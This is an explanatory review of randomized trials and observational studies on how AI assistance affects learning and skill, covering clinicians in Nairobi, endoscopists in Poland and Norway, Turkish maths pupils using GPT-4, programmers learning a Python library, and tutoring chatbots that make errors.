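*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized trial. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed the results of 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or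 suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The team had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The odds of a better rating for written diagnoses and treatment plans were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. Both studies found that AI Consult improves what clinicians write down, but neither showed that it makes patients healthier.

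Experienced Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% (42 alerts) as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases, which suggests that Penda's clinicians lost more by not using good advice than by accepting bad advice. The published totals don't show how often clinicians followed the 42 poor alerts.

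### Whether the clinicians learned

Korom and colleagues looked for learning in the first color that AI Consult gave each part of a record, before the clinician had received any feedback on that part. In the AI group, the share of visits with at least one red among these first colors fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In the other group, where nobody saw the colors, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Changes to the software can't explain this difference, because it checked both groups' records. The fall also appeared in the history checks alone, so it wasn't only the result of early alerts about the history improving treatment later in the same visit.

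These clinicians had evidently learned something, though part of it may have been what to write to avoid an alert. The alert colors are also only a rough guide to whether a treatment plan contains a mistake. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the plan's final color was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green.

Korom and colleagues estimate that the learning prevented one important initial treatment error for every seven to ten patients. They count every avoided red rating as an avoided error. If moving from red to green lowers the chance of an error by only 34 percentage points, the learning prevented closer to one error for every 20 or 30 patients.

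The alerts may not account for all of the improvement, either. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left serious (red) alerts unresolved almost as often as those without it would have, and their diagnostic and treatment errors did not clearly fall. Penda then began coaching them, chose a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they compared with the others. By the end, the AI group left a red alert unresolved in 20% of visits, half the rate in the other group. Clinicians might learn much less if their employer installs the same software without the coaching.

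Above all, the researchers did not switch AI Consult off for the clinicians who had been using it, so the study did not measure how they performed without it. A clinician who knows a check is coming may take more care than she would without one.

Data from the later trial might provide the missing test of whether the lessons lasted. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the first study ended. If Penda assigned clinicians afresh, many in the trial's control group had just used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks, and they could be compared with control clinicians who had never used it. No such comparison seems to have been published, and Agweyu and colleagues leave open whether long reliance on the tool could erode skill.

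### Polish endoscopists without their AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. The AI in the Polish study is an image-recognition system, not a chatbot. It marks anything on the live video that looks like a polyp, without explaining why. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

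In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterward, the system was on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In roughly three months before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

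According to a journal comment quoted by Scimex, this is the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill that a machine has taken over.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data an important gap and thinks the patients examined before and after the AI probably differed in ways the analysis missed. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

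The results with the AI switched on are also hard to interpret, because they fit two explanations. On those examinations, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their earlier 28.4%. The new patients or the heavier workload could have lowered the rate to about 22% for everyone, and the AI could then have raised it to 25% without anyone having lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that working with AI lowered unaided performance, and that this may have made AI look more helpful in earlier trials than it is.

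Decades of skill are also unlikely to have disappeared so quickly. The analysis includes an average of only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per endoscopist, after leaving out the first 100 procedures at each center. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced endoscopists' skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to dismiss the passage of time as the cause of the drop, but it also counts against lost skill as the cause.

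A change in attention is more plausible. Someone used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when none appears. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when the AI was on.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to call this "skill reallocation". They argue that clinicians practice less of what a tool does reliably and may put the effort into something else, such as examining blind spots. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, which would fit their view, but there were too few to rule out a real decline. In a reply printed with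 the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues say that they meant their study to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is not directly comparable with the rate in the Polish study.

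| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the AI, but the experienced ones did not. Less skilled clinicians also gained more from AI in skin-cancer diagnosis. After the AI was removed, neither group clearly differed from its starting point. The less experienced group seemed to have gained four points, but this gain disappeared when the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

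The experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times in Poland. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible.

Both studies could be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once endoscopists stop using AI, as one would expect if the problem is attention.

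They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. Endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster, while the others did not clearly change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls this "a reassuring signal". It is somewhat reassuring, but endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the AI. Sánchez reviewed the literature on AI and clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

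### When the advice comes, and whether it gives a reason

The two tools give advice at different moments. AI Consult flags errors after a clinician has written down a decision, and gives the reason. If it flags an antibiotic because the patient has a viral infection, she can apply the same reasoning to the next patient. The colonoscopy system marks a polyp while the endoscopist is still searching. She can see what the polyp looks like but can't tell whether she would have found it herself, so she gets little feedback on her searching.

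This could explain why one group seemed to learn and the other to lose ground. Clinicians can learn from feedback on their own attempts. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) cites a study in which primary care professionals' diagnostic performance improved by 22% after they trained on simulated cases with AI feedback. In the skin-lesion experiments, answering before seeing the AI did not improve final accuracy, but those experiments did not test what people learned.

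Still, the Nairobi and Polish studies differ in too many ways to show that timing explains their different results. The Nairobi clinicians had less training, so they had more to learn, and they had coaches. They also mostly needed to remember rules and complete a record, while the endoscopists had to stay alert through a long visual search. Researchers measured the Nairobi clinicians with the AI on and the Polish endoscopists with it off. If Penda had switched AI Consult off, its clinicians might have done worse too. Endoscopists in Norway used a different tool that also marks polyps during the search, and they showed no clear lasting loss.

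None of these studies ran a fair test, which would give similar clinicians the same advice, either before or after they decide and with or without a reason, and then take the advice away.

### Doctors who train with AI from the start

An expert who relies on AI has already learned to work without it, but a trainee may never learn to. In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They want training programs to include regular sessions without AI.

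The little direct evidence available suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught the AI-trained endoscopists to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

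The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and it was retrospective, so the three who trained with AI may have been better endoscopists already. Even if all three had outperformed every doctor in the other group, there would be a one in 20 probability of that happening by chance. The result is a reason to doubt that training with AI must leave doctors helpless without it, but it is weak evidence that training with AI is better than training without it.

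The results from the less experienced Norwegians don't settle the matter, because all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began and so had already started to learn the skill without the study's AI.

Even less is known about trainees who use LLMs. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez fear that medical students who ask an AI first will get less practice at forming their own diagnoses, and they recommend that students commit to a diagnosis before asking. They also say that existing studies are not direct evidence that AI use causes a decline in students' reasoning. Finding out whether it does would mean following students for years and regularly testing them without AI. Schools can run a shorter version of that test much more easily because pupils already sit exams on their own.

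## High-school mathematics with and without safeguards

In the fall of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4, then took an exam on the same material on their own. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that pupils who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than pupils who had practiced with books. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, also offers some evidence on whether the chatbot's wrong answers or the lost practice caused the lower scores.

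### How the sessions worked

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved examples on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems. Finally, they put away their books and laptops and took an exam in which each question tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted toward grades, so pupils had a reason to try hard on the exam, but also to get the practice answers right by any means.

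The groups differed only in how they practiced. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group had laptops running GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chat window whose prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the pupil and do as the pupil asked. The third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but used a much longer prompt. The researchers assigned whole classes to the groups. Because the school fills its ordinary classes at random, the groups should have been about equally able. The main analysis leaves out the honors classes, which the school doesn't fill at random.

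Teachers supplied material for GPT Tutor's prompt on each problem. In one 11th-grade problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. The prompt contained the answer, 2*x* − 3*y* + 13 = 0, and the steps: find the slope of the original line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have the same slope, then write the equation and simplify it. It also listed likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2, and how to respond to them. General instructions told GPT-4 to ask what the pupil had already tried, start with small hints and never give the full solution. GPT Base had to work out the answer itself and would give it to the pupil.

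### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than the control group's, while the GPT Tutor group's were about the same. These are relative changes, not percentage points, and the control group's grades were low to begin with. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the figures needed to put them on a 100-point scale:

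| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The 17% is therefore a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. A simpler preregistered comparison, which doesn't adjust for pupils' earlier grades, gives a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points below the control group to 2 points above it, so any effect on the exam was probably small.

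GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on what pupils could do alone. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought that both groups with GPT-4 were learning much more than the control group. The GPT Tutor classes also had laptops, so the laptops probably don't explain why the GPT Base group did worse.

Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that he had not expected AI to harm learning (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). The study covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new. Pupils took each exam straight after practicing, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

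### What pupils asked for and what they believed

Judging by the chat logs, most pupils seem to have used GPT Base to get answers. Bastani and colleagues sorted the first message that each pupil sent about each problem. Depending on the session, between about half and two-thirds of these messages to GPT Base either asked for the answer or repeated the question. GPT Base already had the question, so repeating it amounted to asking for the solution. Only 8% to 15% of first messages asked for help. Pupils seldom opened with an answer of their own, so GPT Base had few wrong guesses to agree with, and sycophancy probably contributed little to the result.

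Pupils used GPT Tutor differently, partly because it did not give them the answer. By the fourth session, the most common first message was the pupil's own attempt (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). Pupils also sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13% more time with it.

After each exam, the researchers asked pupils how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The GPT Base group's answers did not clearly differ from the control group's, even though its exam results were worse. The GPT Tutor group rated its performance higher than the control group rated its own, but its results were no better. Pupils also said how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the AI's help. Despite its lower marks, the GPT Base group offered about two minutes more than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group offered nearly four minutes more.

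Weaker pupils gained more from GPT Base during practice. Pupils whose grades were below the median the year before scored 17.8 points higher than similar pupils in the control group, compared with about 10 points higher for those above the median. On the exam, the estimated losses were 4.2 points for the weaker pupils and 6.8 for the stronger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is therefore no evidence in the study that weaker pupils lose more, though they had fewer marks to lose. GPT-4 narrowed the spread of grades within classes during practice, but not on the exam.

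### Wrong answers or lost practice

GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8% (percentages are rounded). Pupils could have done badly on the exam because GPT Base had taught them wrong methods or because they had copied its answers and never practiced.

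The pairing of practice and exam questions let Bastani and colleagues test the first possibility, that wrong methods had misled pupils. If so, the GPT Base group should have lost most on exam questions whose paired practice problems GPT Base tended to get wrong. During practice, GPT Base's benefit to pupils was 44.8 points smaller on a problem where it always used a wrong method than on one it always solved correctly. On the matching exam question, the corresponding difference was only 2.9 points, indistinguishable from zero.

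Pupils know arithmetic fairly well, so those who followed GPT Base's working should have caught many of its arithmetic slips. But these slips reduced its benefit during practice about as much as wrong methods did (49.2 points), which also suggests that pupils were copying. Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base harmed learning mainly because pupils used it as a "crutch".

The conclusion is plausible, but the test is too imprecise to establish it. The researchers' estimates imply this formula for the GPT Base group's exam scores, in points:

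change = −3.5 − 2.9 × (share of wrong methods) − 9.9 × (share of arithmetic slips)

With GPT Base's actual error rates, this comes to −3.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −5.5, almost exactly the measured loss. The best estimate is therefore that about two-thirds of the harm would have remained if GPT Base had made no mistakes. But that remaining loss of 3.5 points could be due to chance. The estimated effect of wrong methods, 2.9, could also be as high as about 10.7, in which case wrong methods would account for 4.5 points of the loss.

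Comparing GPT Base with GPT Tutor can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of giving students answers at all, because GPT Tutor both had the right answers and was designed not to reveal them. The study had no group whose chatbot gave correct answers on demand. That group would be the most relevant today, because current models, unlike GPT-4, seldom get school mathematics wrong.

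If wrong answers caused the harm, better models should already have removed most of it, but they would not have done so if the cause was lost practice. The researchers estimate that an error-free GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. With such a model, teachers would see excellent homework from pupils who might still do worse on the exam.

### An assistant that had the right answers

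Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came close to testing the missing group. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 US adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, they gave GPT-5 every problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and immediately get a correct reply. After 11 or 12 problems, they removed the assistant without warning, and participants had to solve three more problems alone. The control group did the same problems without AI. Participants in both groups saw the solution after a wrong answer and could skip problems without penalty.

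The table shows the results on the three problems that everyone did alone.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 in the AI group, whose weaker members could get their answers from GPT-5. If both groups started with the same share of weak participants, about 44 weak participants stayed in the AI group. If those 44 failed every test problem, the rest solved about 75%, the same as the control group. Liu and colleagues recognized the problem,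 and in the second experiment they excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI. The groups then lost similar shares of participants, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (p = 0.019).

That 6-point gap is better evidence for the lost-practice explanation than anything in the Turkish study, because the assistant made no errors. But the gap may not be purely a loss of skill. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each experiment the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. Some of those who skipped might have failed anyway, but others may not have wanted to work out a fraction by hand after GPT-5 had been doing it for them. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to having answers in seconds, which makes unaided work feel harder. In the second experiment, however, the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

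The participants also had little reason to keep trying, since their pay didn't depend on their answers, whereas the Turkish pupils' exams counted toward their grades. The experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people immediately, so the effect may wear off quickly.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used GPT-5 to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't show that asking for hints is safe. Those who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had practiced without AI. The non-users must have been more able or more motivated, even though the groups' scores on the short test beforehand did not clearly differ. The same could be true of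 the people who asked for hints.

### Programmers learning a new library

Most adults learned fractions long ago, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One had to print a message every second while other functions ran, and the other had to retrieve records and handle missing ones.

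Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. It asked them to explain concepts, say what code does and find bugs.

According to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67% (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, the same number as in the Turkish study, but here it means percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms. They also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.

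The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in the AI group finished both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on finding bugs. Programmers in the control group had run into more errors while working and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognize them. Someone who lets an assistant write all the code misses that practice, and so is less able to notice the assistant's mistakes.

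More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the control group scored higher than the AI group at every level of experience. The groups at each level are too small to show whether experience reduced the loss, but experience evidently didn't prevent the loss. These programmers were experts in Python but beginners in Trio, and having a correct solution did not teach them to use the library.

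Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
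| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the control group, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. The people who had the assistant write code and then asked about it got much the same code as those who let it write everything. But only two people did this, and the more curious or able programmers may have chosen the better methods, as with the people who asked GPT-5 for hints. The instructions also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which probably encouraged some to hand the work to the assistant, much as a deadline would for an employee.

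### Homework since ChatGPT

None of these experiments followed anyone for longer than a semester. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in several years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read and move things on the screen.

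Before ChatGPT's release, the difference between the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems was fairly stable. Over the next 11 quarters, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31.3% among high-school students, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school students. Fifth-graders, who probably have less access to chatbots, showed no detectable change. The relative time also didn't change when college students took a placement test under supervision, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

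College students also became worse at word problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. On randomly assigned questions, their odds of a right answer fell by 25% over the same period, which would lower a 70% chance of getting a word problem right to about 64%. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as expected if students were using AI during the test.

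Rismanchian and colleagues could not tell which students used a chatbot, and something other than chatbots may have affected the two kinds of problem differently. But a change in teaching or in the students is unlikely to have made results worse under supervision and better without it. Time spent on word problems also kept falling while chatbots were becoming much more accurate at mathematics. More students were also using chatbots, so the decline doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, but there is no sign that better models brought students back to practicing.

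### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning, even when they can do students' work for them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT without safeguards. All the students then took a short test without ChatGPT.

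Students with access to ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. Some of that gain may come from cheating, because more of the students who had been using ChatGPT broke the rules on this test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking explains about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the advantage was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

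The students mostly used ChatGPT in ways that the Turkish pupils did not. Of those who used it, 61% only worked with it, typically by having it explain concepts, and 9%, about six people, only had it do the work for them. Those six or so wrote much better essays than the control group while they had ChatGPT, but no better ones a week later without it. With so few people, the comparison shows little by itself, though it fits the results for the programmers.

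The tasks also differed in what students lost by letting a chatbot do the work. In Turkey, students trained for the exam by solving practice problems, so those who copied the answers missed that training. At Middlebury, the test covered facts and concepts that students could learn by reading. Letting ChatGPT draft part of the essay left more time for reading, and students with access did spend more of their time reading and searching. A chatbot may therefore help someone learn what gene editing is but hinder them in learning to solve equations.

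The loss with GPT Base also differs from the average result in other research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), whereas GPT Base produced a loss of about the same size. However, many of the 14 studies tested tools designed for teaching, and Contractor and Reyes observe in an earlier version of the paper that losses often come from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

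The Middlebury students knew a test was coming, could win money for correct answers and worked in a room with two proctors. A teenager doing homework at night may be more tempted to ask for the answer. GPT Tutor removed that option, which seems to have prevented most of the harm, but the pupils who used it still learned no more than those with a textbook.

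## Tutoring systems that err or are supervised

In the Turkish experiment, GPT Tutor had a teacher's solution to every problem, but a chatbot without one has to judge the student's work by itself. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) studied children who built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language, with help from Google's Gemini. The researchers classified 1,170 of Gemini's responses in the classroom. The child had made a mistake in 555 cases, and Gemini missed it in 371 of them (67%). It told one child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. A child who is still learning what nesting means is unlikely to notice that error.

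### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured how often learners catch such errors. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic being taught. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a problem using a button under every response, and received a small bonus for doing so.

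In *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. They got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right when the chatbot erred, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Errors were easier to catch in this study than they usually are, because the researchers had asked participants to look for problems and given them a textbook to check against. Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their low accuracy suggests that most did not notice. The comparison group had a chatbot that was always right, so the gap of about 35 points includes both harm from the errors and help that the other participants missed, as in the trial that gave physicians planted errors. The groups may also have differed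 in other ways, because the study was a quasi-experiment.

The chatbot's errors reduced accuracy more among participants who knew less statistics and among women. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report the errors. People who report fewer errors don't necessarily solve fewer problems, so the evidence that errors do more harm to people with little prior knowledge is stronger than the evidence that they do more harm to non-native English speakers.

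Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works fairly well for an expert, but a beginner may have no belief about the question, or a wrong belief that the chatbot's answer matches. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly. Li suggests that teachers might keep such chatbots out of a course until students have learned the basics. This would protect beginners from errors but also withhold help when they have most to gain from it.

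### Wrong feedback that did not stop people learning

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a preregistered randomized experiment. They assigned 252 learners to four groups, which worked on 12 mathematics problems. One group got LLM feedback that was always right, another got feedback that was wrong half the time, a third got feedback that was always wrong, and the fourth got none. Learners whose feedback was always wrong learned significantly more than those who got none, as did those whose feedback was always right.

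Steinbach and colleagues think the always-wrong group learned because its members noticed the errors and worked harder on the problems. That group spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not detectably change how much the errors affected learning.

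The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. With about 63 people per group and only two test questions per lesson, this could be chance. If the lack of gain is real, it matters more than the result for the always-wrong group, because real tutoring chatbots are wrong only some of the time. A learner who gets mixed feedback has to judge each piece separately, whereas constant errors would soon give them reason to distrust all of it.

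The two experiments probably had different results because their learners were not equally able to check what they were told. Learners who had just solved an equation could compare the feedback with their own working, but Li's participants were asking a chatbot to explain ideas they had not yet learned.

### Warnings, short answers and expressions of doubt

*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested a warning meant to make learners more careful. In the study, 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo practiced systems of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some pupils saw a message saying that Maddox can make mistakes, while the rest saw one that only told them to read his messages carefully.

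Pupils who were warned about Maddox asked him for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but they made about as many errors. The extra hints also came from Maddox, so asking for them wasn't verification. The researchers had written all his hints in advance, so he never made a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch one.

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot worded its answers. When it wrote less, learners were better at spotting logical errors but didn't consult other sources more. When it expressed uncertainty in every answer, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. If a chatbot sounds unsure about everything, learners can't tell which answers to doubt, and they will reject some correct ones.

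### A physics tutor with the instructor's notes

A teacher can check the material before the chatbot uses it, instead of asking students to check the chatbot. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, did this in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In two consecutive weeks, 194 students had one lesson on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor and the other in class, so each served as their own comparison.

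The class was a demanding standard to meet because students worked on problems with their peers while the instructor gave feedback, a method that generally works better than lecturing. The AI tutor used the same activities. KQED reports that Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, so it had written solutions to work from and did not need to solve the physics problems itself. The researchers instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

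*AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, Liang's summary of the preprint, reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. This is a large effect for a comparison with good teaching. But it comes from two lessons at a very selective university, and Kestin helped build the tutor he was testing. The trial didn't test the tutor without the notes, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from them.

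Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the researchers recommend AI tutoring as a student's first substantial introduction to difficult material, which would leave class time for more advanced work. Li recommends almost the opposite. Both could be right, because starting with a chatbot is safe for a beginner if somebody competent has checked what it will teach, but risky if nobody has.

Larger trials have had mixed results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised exams taken on paper. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026), a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a US public university, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course.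 The estimated losses were greater for first-generation college students. Participation in the online course system fell even more, by 0.90 standard deviations. This suggests that students did worse because they practiced less rather than because the tutor misled them, a problem that having a teacher check the content does not by itself solve.

### Tutors who approve every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which human tutors supervised a chatbot. Eedi is a London company whose online mathematics platform many UK schools use. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint and the other 74 entered a text chat. The platform chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the chat messages alone or LearnLM,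 a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace before the pupil saw them. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

LearnLM also had written material to rely on. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a common misconception, so the prompt included the probable reason for the pupil's mistake, along with the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the right answer. The prompt also contained instructions to ask guiding questions and not to give the answer away.

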